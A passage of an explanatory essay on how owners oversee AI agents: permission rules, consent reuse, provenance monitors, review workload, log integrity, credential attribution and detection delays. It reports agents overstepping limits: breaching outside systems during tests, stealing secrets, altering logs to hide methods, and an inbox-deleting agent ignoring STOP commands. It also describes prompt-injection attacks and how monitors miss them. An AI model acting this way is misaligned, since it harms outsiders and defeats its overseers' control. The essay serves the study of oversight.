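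Clearer requests can help. In paired tests, Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't explicitly state what it could touch, and in none when it did. But owners rarely write out such limits, and the harness doesn't enforce them. It would enforce a permission rule, but such a rule usually can't distinguish `.env.old` from the unneeded files next to it.

### Permitted steps, forbidden result

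A different failure occurs when each action is acceptable but their combined effect isn't. Even careful checks of individual actions may not reveal it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent is allowed to read the invoices, create files and email the auditor. While reading, it finds a supplier's note containing hidden instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

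The request would send the auditor the data that the user wanted to keep back, but the email tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine. An owner looking at the request would probably approve it, and a standing permission to email the auditor would let it through without a prompt. To see the problem, someone has to connect the attachment to its source and to the original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that makes this connection by tracking where files come from. If software writes a file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives the new file all of their ancestry:

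L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources that contributed to z, so `report.csv` keeps its link to the raw invoices whatever the agent names it. Knowing the sources isn't enough to identify a violation, because a permitted file of totals also comes from the raw invoices. The monitor also has to record whether the agent copied the rows or calculated something from them, then compare that history with the user's restriction. It can return "allowed", "violation" or, if part of the history is missing, "unknown".

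In a test with 120 forbidden actions, the monitor detected 89.2%. Detecting 80 of those actions required knowledge of earlier steps. Of these 80, the monitor caught 69 with its full record, 51 with incomplete records, and only 16 when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps. The agents ran on small open models and the researchers scripted the cases, so the monitor may do worse against a determined attacker or with unfamiliar tools.

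The researchers also asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse requests, half of which were harmful. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Showing them the original restriction and a full log reduced this to 32.5%, and a short statement of the combined consequence reduced it to 24.2%. The last improvement is uncertain because the interval around the adjusted difference of 7.9 points includes zero. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the statement (85.8%) than with the conventional prompt (91.7%). In real use, harmful requests would be much rarer and people would have less reason to be suspicious.

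Permitted actions can combine badly even without an attacker. UpGuard found permission to stage changes to code in 32.6% of the settings files it examined, to commit them in 24.5% and to push them to a remote repository in 19.7%. An agent with all three permissions can publish its own mistakes before anyone reviews them, though its owner may think of the permissions as separate conveniences.

### A narrower way to reuse consent

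Owners need a way to avoid answering the same question repeatedly. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) propose reusing consent only for actions that carry no more risk than the one the owner approved. Their system, ConLeash, sits between the agent and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving agents access to files, email and other services.

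ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where its input comes from, where its output goes, how sensitive the data is, and what effect the call has. Li and colleagues write this as φ = ⟨l_i, l_o, τ, E⟩. A new call φ may reuse an earlier approval φ′ if it stays within the approved limit on every property, written φ ⊑ φ′. Otherwise, ConLeash requests approval again.

If an agent asks to search `/project/sales/` for prices, an ordinary "always allow" would approve the search tool for every location. ConLeash instead lets the owner limit the permission to the current file or the surrounding folder. If she chooses the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of `/home/` still requires one because it takes input from a wider area. Permission to read a file also doesn't cover deleting it.

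An owner can also set restrictions that no later approval overrides, such as "never send files outside `/project/` to external recipients." ConLeash tracks sensitive data through later steps, so compressing a private file before emailing it wouldn't get around the restriction. This addresses some of the combined effects that approving actions one at a time misses.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. Among 1,435 tool calls, they identified 291 that went beyond an earlier approval, such as one that deleted a folder in a different project. ConLeash caught 278, and "always allow" caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used its definition of a boundary, and "always allow" doesn't check for boundaries. Many of the 291 calls may have been harmless, but the result shows how often an agent goes beyond the situation in which its owner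 gave permission.

In one study, 16 people each used both ConLeash and a conventional prompt. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the conventional prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Before the study, 13 had said they used "always allow" simply to make prompts stop. A limited version of "always allow" would be useful to people who would click it anyway.

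The researchers recruited a small sample through university mailing lists and LinkedIn. One of them moderated each session by video call, which may have encouraged participants to favour the new system. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show what people do after months of prompts. Even if people are more willing to give limited permissions, they may not refuse when the agent reaches the limit. In Yan's experiment, people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their own "ask" rules sent to them for a decision.

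ConLeash also depends on a language model to classify each tool call, so a misclassification can let an action through or cause an unnecessary prompt. Some restrictions, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague for it to enforce. It can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A permission can become too broad without anyone changing it. In March, an owner might allow an agent to run Python commands so that it can run a harmless data script. By September, the same project may contain customer records and a password for the company's live database. Her rule is still in the settings file and isn't limited to that script, so it now gives the agent access to the records and the password. UpGuard notes that such a rule stays in place once added and recommends reviewing old permissions, but an owner who wrote it to save time has little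 reason to look at it again.

Credentials can outlast their purpose in the same way. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, an opinion article by an executive at the access-management company JumpCloud, describes how this happens. A team lends an agent an existing account or key to test whether the agent is useful. When the trial goes well, the agent moves into everyday use with the original credential still active, and new tasks then bring more permissions.

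The author has an interest in selling a solution, but the sequence is plausible because each decision in it is reasonable at the time. Setting an expiry date at the start would force someone to reconsider the permission. Otherwise, according to the article, an agent that inherited its creator's permissions can remain active after that person changes jobs.

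## Can an owner keep up with what the agent does?

An owner who no longer wants to approve every action can still watch the agent work, answer when it stops to ask a question, or read the log afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about two-thirds of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect agents during a task, and a similar share said they check logs or reasoning traces.

An owner who watches the agent has to give it her full attention for as long as it runs, and she sees only what appears on the screen. Answering the agent's questions takes far less time, but the agent or its harness decides when to ask, so she isn't asked about a harmful action that neither of them flags. She can read a log whenever she likes, including entries from overnight, but only after the agent has acted.

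### How long the reviewing takes

Suppose that in an eight-hour day an agent takes 720 actions that somebody ought to review. At 15 seconds each, the review would take three hours.

Fifteen seconds is realistic for a quick look. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a conventional prompt, and participants approved more than half of the harmful requests. People who also saw the user's original restriction and a full log took 38.6 seconds and approved about a third. They also reported a heavier workload, scoring 44.3 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for those with the conventional prompt. At their pace, reviewing 720 actions would take seven hours and 43 minutes.

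The load grows in proportion to the number of agents. If k agents each produce λ actions an hour that need review, and each review takes s seconds, the share of the owner's time that reviewing takes up is

ρ = kλs / 3600

With 720 actions in eight hours, λ is 90:

| Agents | At 15 seconds per action | At 38.6 seconds per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 193% |
| 3 | 113% | 290% |
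| 4 | 150% | 386% |

An owner falls behind when reviewing her agents' actions takes more time than she has. Three agents produce 270 actions an hour, and at 15 seconds each she can review 240, so she ends an eight-hour day with 240 unread actions, which take another hour to review. If the agents wait for her, they slow down to her pace, and she loses much of the benefit of running three. If they carry on, she reviews their actions late, and the delay grows every hour. Even a single agent, working around the clock at 90 actions an hour, produces 2,160 actions a day, which take nine hours to review.

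Most people don't run agents like this, at least while they are sitting at the keyboard. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted at least 25 minutes or so in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, but have since shortened somewhat. These figures cover only interactive sessions, not agents that people leave running on their own.

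Reading a random tenth of the actions would take an owner only 18 minutes, but a single harmful action would have a 10% chance of being in her sample. If she recognises harm in the sample as often as Hossain's participants did with the full log, her overall chance of catching that action is just under 7%.

An owner would do better to review the actions that matter most than to try to read everything. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business and developer customers, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 720 actions would include about six, few enough to review properly. Finding those six is hard, because a command like `make clean` looks the same whether or not it destroys the only copy of something. The Claude model that produced the 0.8% estimate looked at each call in isolation, so it may have missed some irreversible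 actions for the same reason.

### What people notice while they watch

Live supervision seems to help with some mistakes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied websites with manipulative designs, such as a pre-ticked consent box or an extra item slipped into a shopping basket. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. The agent, OpenAI's Operator, clicked through websites on the user's behalf. Participants watched recordings that showed its written plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the video, let it play on to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed.

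People avoided the pre-ticked box 33.3% of the time when working alone and 80.0% when supervising. For trick questions, avoidance rose from 45.5% to 81.8%. Across the 16 designs, it rose for ten, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. (The paper's text says supervision helped in 14 of the 16, which seems to count the ties.)

How much of this improvement came from the supervisors is unclear. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. For those 11, supervised avoidance was between 90.9% and 100%. For the five where the decision fell to a person, it was much lower:

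| Design | Working alone | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Only about 11 people tried each design in each condition, so one person's choice moves a figure by around nine percentage points. Still, the supervisors did worst on the designs where Operator handed them the decision, and those designs were also the hardest for people working alone.

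Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. Eight described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, often missing steps as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Many avoided a trap without recognising it because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This is sensible, but it works only when the agent's behaviour looks odd.

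An attacker who has taken control of an agent will try to make its behaviour look normal. For *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online to work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Each person did three tasks from a set of nine, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or booking travel. In the email task, a malicious message made the agent send out private information and then delete the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted "unsure" as a yes.

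The reported rate of noticing an attack was 8.6% with only a one-off notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every answer, and 25.0% with an alert that stopped the work until the user acknowledged it. Only 2.7% correctly identified the attack. The paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. Another table counts 85 of the 303 people as having noticed an attack, which suggests that the percentages are per task rather than per person, though most people missed most attacks on either reading.

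The alerts helped much more when users could easily check the result. In a web-search task, users noticed the attack 9.8% of the time with the notice and 50% with the alert. In the email task, the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%, probably because checking would have meant reconstructing what the agent had sent and deleted. The alert appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product would first need a way to detect suspicious output. Warnings can also backfire, since people who saw reminders or alerts but missed the attack often said they trusted the agent more afterwards because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them.

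These attacks were designed to escape attention and targeted accounts that belonged to nobody, so the rates don't apply to ordinary mistakes. An owner would probably notice if half of her inbox disappeared, but she is less likely to notice one extra email that leaves no trace in her sent folder.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users supervise differently from beginners. According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that share is over 40%. Interruptions also become more common, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

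Anthropic interprets this as users shifting, with experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters and doesn't require approving every action. This is the best argument for an owner who doesn't want to answer prompts. Within Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

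However, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many problems people miss. The data don't show whether users who interrupt 9% of turns were watching the other 91%. Most interruptions also aren't about danger. The most common reason Anthropic lists was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anyone who reached 750 sessions within a few months of signing up is also an unusually heavy user, who might have worked this way from the start.

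Among Anthropic's API customers, who build their own agents on its models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. This drop fits the arithmetic above, since approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Some customers may review the work later in ways Anthropic can't see.

An agent that knows when to ask can partly make up for what its owner misses. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments. An owner who relies on these questions is relying on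 the agent to recognise its own overreach. In Qu and colleagues' example, Claude Code deleted the only copy of a live system's passwords without asking.

An owner also has to be watching the agent to interrupt it. All of the interruption figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person had the program open. An owner on a train might see a notification, but she isn't watching the agent, so she depends on the log.

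### What a log leaves out

A typical log entry might show that the agent ran `make clean && make` at 14:10 and that the command finished without an error. The owner can see which command ran, but not which files it deleted, unless the program printed their names. Recording those effects requires comparing the files before and after the command, or having the operating system log each change.

Many agents also record a reason for each action, and owners find these explanations helpful. But the same model generates the reason, so it may not be what caused the action. Tang and colleagues required some of the agents they tested to state their reasons. When an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o avoided an emotionally manipulative offer, it wrote that it was "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price" and didn't mention the manipulation. The researchers concluded that it had probably avoided the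 offer by accident, though an owner who saw only the outcome might have credited it with good judgement.

An attacker can also corrupt the agent's reasons. In a travel task that Li and colleagues designed, someone had tampered with a booking tool's description so that the agent inflated a competitor's price. The agent then made a well-argued recommendation based on the false price. An owner reading a log of that reasoning would find the problem only by checking the price elsewhere.

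Other actions never reach the log, so an owner who reads every line of it could still miss them. The harness logs a Python script as one call, even if the script starts other programs. If the agent uses a key to start a job on a cloud service, the rest of the job appears only in that service's records, if it keeps any.

The agent may also be able to change the log. Claude Code keeps its log in a file on the machine where it works, so it can edit or delete that file unless a rule or a sandbox prevents it. Even without an attack, an agent told to free disk space could reasonably decide to delete old logs.

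A log is much better evidence if the agent can't alter it. The recorder that Hossain and colleagues built sits outside the agent and stores the calls it actually makes, with their arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's own description of what it did. Their design assumes that an attacker can't tamper with the recorder. A real installation would have to ensure this, for example by sending each entry to another machine where the agent's account can add entries but not change them. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. This reveals edits, but it can't reveal an action that was never recorded.

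Complete records are harder to achieve. Hossain's monitor labels an action "unknown" when there is a gap in its records, which is more accurate than assuming the action is safe. But when the researchers removed some of the records and blocked every action with an unknown history, the agent completed only 76.7% of its harmless runs. An owner whose tools keep patchy records would have to put up with many false stops or let some actions go unchecked.

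A more complete log can expose more secrets. *Back to the Future*, a post by two security specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. If an agent types a password into a command, a log of every command will contain that password. The owner needs to remove such secrets from the log or restrict access to it, including the agent's.

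### Whose name is in the log

Suppose an owner's email account sends a confidential file to the wrong person. The mail provider's log records the account, the time and the recipient. If the agent signs in with the owner's password, the log names the owner as the sender whether the email came from her, her agent or a thief who had copied the password.

The agent's own log might show whether the owner or the agent sent the file, if the log is complete and nobody has altered it. But the provider can't see that log and has little reason to trust a copy from the owner's computer. A dishonest owner could also exploit the uncertainty by sending the file herself and blaming the agent. Security specialists call the missing property non-repudiation, which means that a person can't credibly deny an action the record attributes to her.

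NIST says that sharing credentials with agents is common and creates gaps in accountability. It is most concerned about fields such as finance and health, where people need to prove who authorised a transaction. An agent installed under the owner's local account causes the same problem, because every command it runs uses her permissions and is attributed to her.

Long-lived keys make attribution harder still. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to a service, and it works for whoever holds it. If an owner gives the same key to three agents and a backup script, the service treats them all as one user. If the key leaks from a log a year later, the thief's requests look the same as those from the agents and the script. Many such keys also give broad access, so the log can't show that a request went beyond what the owner intended that agent to do.

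As a remedy, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The log could then show that a particular agent sent the file on the owner's behalf. Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets a service issue a limited token so that the owner doesn't have to hand over her password. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession ties the token to a secret key held by the program, which makes a stolen token useless in many cases. The token can also expire quickly, so a copy in an old log is of little use.

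This is easier for companies than for individuals. A company can register its agents and decide which accounts they use. An online shop can't control which agent a customer uses, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. NIST says work on linking agents' credentials to individual users is at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

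Even when an agent has a separate identity, a log showing that it requested an action and that its owner clicked "allow" doesn't prove that she read the request. NIST notes that people who click out of habit undermine the accountability that approval is supposed to provide.

There is no settled standard for any of this yet. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It is a draft concept paper, published in February 2026 for public comment until 2 April, and consists largely of questions. Two of them concern logs: how to ensure that agents record their actions and intent in a tamper-proof, verifiable way, and how to link those actions back to a human's authorisation.

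Recording an agent's intent is the harder part of the first question. Tamper-proof storage can preserve what the agent wrote about its intentions, even if it was false. A more dependable record would keep the owner's original request beside the agent's actions, so a reader could compare them without relying on the agent's explanation.

Booth and colleagues plan to start with businesses, where an organisation has more control over its agents and a better view of what they do. They may cover agents that belong to individuals later, so the project's first guidance wouldn't be written for an owner who controls her home computer from a phone.

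## How long can harm go on before anyone notices?

An owner who reads a complete and accurate log at breakfast still learns about the night's mistakes after they have happened, though sometimes early enough to prevent the harm. Suppose an agent starts compressing a photo archive at 03:00 and will delete the originals when it finishes at noon. If the owner reads the log at 08:00 and stops the agent at 08:10, she keeps her originals. If the agent instead emailed her tax return to a stranger at 03:00, the harm was complete within seconds, and stopping the agent at 08:10 doesn't undo it.

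### When stopping the agent comes too late

The difference between the two cases depends on three lengths of time:

- c is the time from the start of the harmful behaviour until the harm is complete.
- d is the detection delay, counted from the same start.
- r is the revocation delay, counted from the decision to stop the agent.

Withdrawing permission prevents the harm only if

c > d + r

For the photo archive, c is nine hours, d is five hours and r is ten minutes, so the owner is in time. For the tax return, c is a few seconds, and no realistic detection delay is that short.

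An owner can meet the condition by noticing sooner, stopping the agent faster, or making the harm take longer. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and the agent can't empty it, she loses nothing permanently until then, so she could read the log once a week and still have plenty of time. A log and the power to revoke are good safeguards against harms this slow, even if the owner is often away.

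Many harms consist of one action repeated, such as deleting files one after another. Stopping the agent then saves whatever it hasn't reached yet. If h is the number of harmful actions per hour and N is the expected number before the agent stops, then

N ≈ h(d + r)

When the delays vary from one occasion to the next, d and r stand for their averages. The formula assumes that the rate is steady and that the agent would keep going until stopped. An agent with only 50 files to delete will stop at 50 however long its owner sleeps. The formula also assumes that the owner decides to act as soon as she learns of the problem, because d ends when she learns of it and r begins when she decides. Any time she spends investigating or hesitating in between adds to the total.

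### One night in numbers

The figures here are illustrative. An agent works from 22:00 to 08:00, when its owner reads the log. During the night, the agent sets up a job on a cloud service that emails a wrong invoice to a customer every five minutes, so h is 12. The job keeps running after the agent's session ends.

If the job is equally likely to start at any moment of the night, it goes unseen for between zero and ten hours, or five hours on average. Finding the job and shutting it down takes the owner another hour. The job therefore runs for six hours on average and sends 72 wrong invoices. If it starts just after 22:00, it runs for 11 hours and sends 132.

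| How the owner finds out | Average detection delay | Revocation delay | Total exposure | Wrong invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log at 08:00 | 5 h | 1 h | 6 h | 72 |
| Also reads it at 03:00 | 2 h 30 min | 1 h | 3 h 30 min | 42 |
| Gets an alert after ten minutes | 10 min | 1 h | 1 h 10 min | 14 |
| Gets the alert and stops the job in five minutes | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | 3 |

The alert makes detection 30 times faster, but the owner still needs an hour to stop the job, so exposure falls only to about a fifth of what it was. With the alert in place, a faster way to stop the job would reduce exposure far more than an earlier warning would.

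The alert also has to reach somebody who is awake. If her phone is on silent, she still finds out at 08:00. And some software has to recognise that something is wrong. An unusual number of emails is fairly easy to spot, but a wrong amount on an invoice is not.

Reading the log isn't the same as noticing the problem, either. Suppose the owner overlooks the job with probability m each morning, and gets another chance 24 hours later. The average detection delay in hours becomes

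d = 5 + 24m / (1 − m)

If m is one third, roughly the share of harmful requests that Hossain's participants approved with a full log, d is 17 hours. Shutting down the job takes another hour, so the exposure is 18 hours and the number of invoices is 216, three times as many as before. Even this estimate is probably too low, because it treats each morning's check as independent, and an owner who mistook the entry for a routine job on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday.

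Now suppose that the agent deletes the only copy of a folder, which takes three seconds. An alert after ten minutes comes too late, and even an instant alert would give the owner only three seconds to wake up, understand the message and stop the agent. She loses the folder under every arrangement in the table. Only a backup or a safeguard that acts before the deletion could save it.

### Documented delays

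Organisations rarely publish both when an agent's harmful behaviour began and when they discovered it. Three disclosures from the summer of 2026 give both dates. In each case, agents that an AI laboratory was training or testing gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Who discovered it | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | Agency emailed 10 September, public 24 September |
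| Hugging Face intrusion, found by the victim | 11 July | Shortly before 16 July | Hugging Face | Public 16 July |
| The same intrusion, traced to its source | 11 July | 20 July | OpenAI, while investigating other activity | Hugging Face told 20 July, public 21 July |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | April (earliest case) | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | Organisations told from 27 July, public 30 July |

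An agent that OpenAI had assigned to research public spending on medicines reached non-public parts of the Medicare portal, which publishes statistics about Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, places the access at around four to five in the morning of 19 June, local time (18 June in UTC). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 29 days after that. The agency first saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

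Using the disclosure date would therefore overstate OpenAI's detection delay, giving about 12 weeks when it was at most eight. For Services Australia, 12 weeks is about right, because it did not know about the breach until it read the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

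If the access really lasted only an hour or so, c was about an hour and d was about eight weeks. Revoking the agent's authority after a review in August could not have prevented the harm. An earlier email would still have been useful, because the weakness was still there in mid-September and anyone else who found it in the meantime could have used it. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

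People can also discover an incident without knowing its extent. On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency by email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, in a statement that IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length. This matters for revocation because someone who doesn't know that an agent has taken a password has no reason to change it.

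Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, noticed the agents' activity much faster. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. In an account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face interprets the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools.

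The detection delay could have been anything from a few hours to about four days, because the date of detection is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have detected it on about the 11th, a Saturday, which is hard to reconcile with "earlier this week".

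OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the intrusion. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face again. When OpenAI asked for help revoking those credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026).

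### Alerts that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the intrusion. According to OpenAI's report, an internal team saw around 26 May that an agent was exchanging messages with others through a shared software service and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate what those messages meant. The delay in detection continued because the information hadn't reached the people who could act on it.

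On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the agents' message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. The activity went on for another week, until it overloaded the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, made changes, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

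The alert of 27 June ended the detection delay in the formula for that activity. The revocation delay hadn't begun because nobody had decided to revoke anything, so the eight days in between count as decision time. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping that one run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because agents in later runs carried it out, but a fuller investigation in June would have given the company two more weeks to prepare.

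The response on 19 July was quicker but still slow compared with the agents. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents used stolen credentials at 14:43 to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and an agent created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

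Fully stopping the agents within two and a half hours of the alert would have kept those 956 secrets out of their reach. A professional team investigating an unfamiliar alert on a Sunday could easily need longer. An individual owner would probably take longer still, or might dismiss the alert because she expects unusual activity from an agent doing an unusual task.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review, according to IT-Online. If the monitoring works as described, it would detect harm much sooner. Whether the activity is then stopped quickly depends on how the person paged judges it, and on 27 June the responders misjudged it.

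### Evidence that nobody had read

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of old records that the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had existed for 12 to 16 weeks. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had detected anything.

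The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of the six. But Anthropic found all three incidents within about a day once it knew what to look for, which suggests that the records were good enough but nobody had searched them for this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

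One of the three incidents ended quickly without Anthropic's help. A model published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's own security software removed it. In the formula, d + r was about one hour and h was about 15. This rate can't be projected to 360 systems in a day, because automated scanners install new packages as they appear and may account for many of the early cases. The registry's automatic check limited the damage weeks or months before the model's operator could have. By then, the package had already sent the model credentials belonging to a security company, and the model used them to get into more of that company's systems.

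The later discoveries also depended on the earlier ones. Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's investigation led to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, which led Anthropic to review its tests. The Hugging Face intrusion also led OpenAI to search its earlier runs, where it found the Medicare access. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have uncovered its agents' role through its own alert on 19 July, but the other incidents could easily have gone unnoticed in the records for much longer. None of the organisations in the Medicare and Anthropic cases is known to have noticed the activity before a laboratory told them about it.

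### What these cases can't show

These delays don't provide an estimate for ordinary owners. The operators were laboratories with security staff, monitoring tools and the means to search huge numbers of past runs, which should make their delays shorter than those of somebody running one agent at home. But they were also training and testing models on a vast scale, often with the usual safeguards switched off and in tasks that called for breaking into computers. OpenAI's Medicare review alone covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. Somebody running one agent at home has far fewer actions to check, and the agent is less likely to attack anybody.

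She may also notice some harms sooner because they happen to her. Summer Yue noticed while OpenClaw was still deleting her email. In all three disclosures the harm fell on outsiders, so the operator had no missing files or emptied inbox to notice.

The cases show that even a well-equipped operator that keeps detailed records can take weeks or months to notice harm. One such case is enough to show that a log and a security team don't guarantee that a company will find out in time, but it isn't evidence of how often such companies find out too late.

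A longer list of incidents would not settle the question either, because it could include only harms that somebody has discovered. Suppose one incident begins every day for 100 days, and people discover half of the incidents after 10 days and the other half after 200. On day 100, a list of known incidents contains about 45 of the quickly discovered ones and none of the others, so the average delay on the list is 10 days, while the true average is 105. The longer a harm takes to discover, the more likely it is to be missing from any current list.

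Published cases are also biased in the other direction, toward long delays. An owner who stops her agent five seconds into doing something foolish doesn't publish a report, while a breach that went unnoticed for two months makes the news. The harmful package that lasted only an hour became public because Anthropic was already searching for something worse. Since nobody knows how large either bias is, averaging the published delays would give a precise number with little meaning.

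Agents can add to the first bias by interfering with the evidence. OpenAI's review found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide how they had obtained an answer. Reviewers are more likely to find failed attempts than successful ones.

Even harm that leaves clear evidence can go unnoticed if nobody checks the records again. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these incidents when news of one breach prompted them to search months of old records. An individual owner who reads about a breach at a lab is unlikely to go back through her own agent's old logs, so she will probably never find what she missed.

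## What does revocation stop, and what does it leave behind?

Noticing a mistake early doesn't help much if the owner can't stop the agent, as Summer Yue found with OpenClaw.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini, and it had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. In February 2026, while it was archiving old mail from some of her other accounts, she asked it to look at her real inbox too, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshots and her request, in which she told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to."

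The real inbox was much larger. Yue says its size triggered compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. The agent then began trashing mail in bulk. One of its commands carried the comment "Nuclear option" and targeted everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of messages to keep.

At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. New commands kept appearing in the chat, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. The agent stopped only when she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes there. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails by then. Mail programs usually keep trashed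 messages for a while, so she may have recovered most of them.

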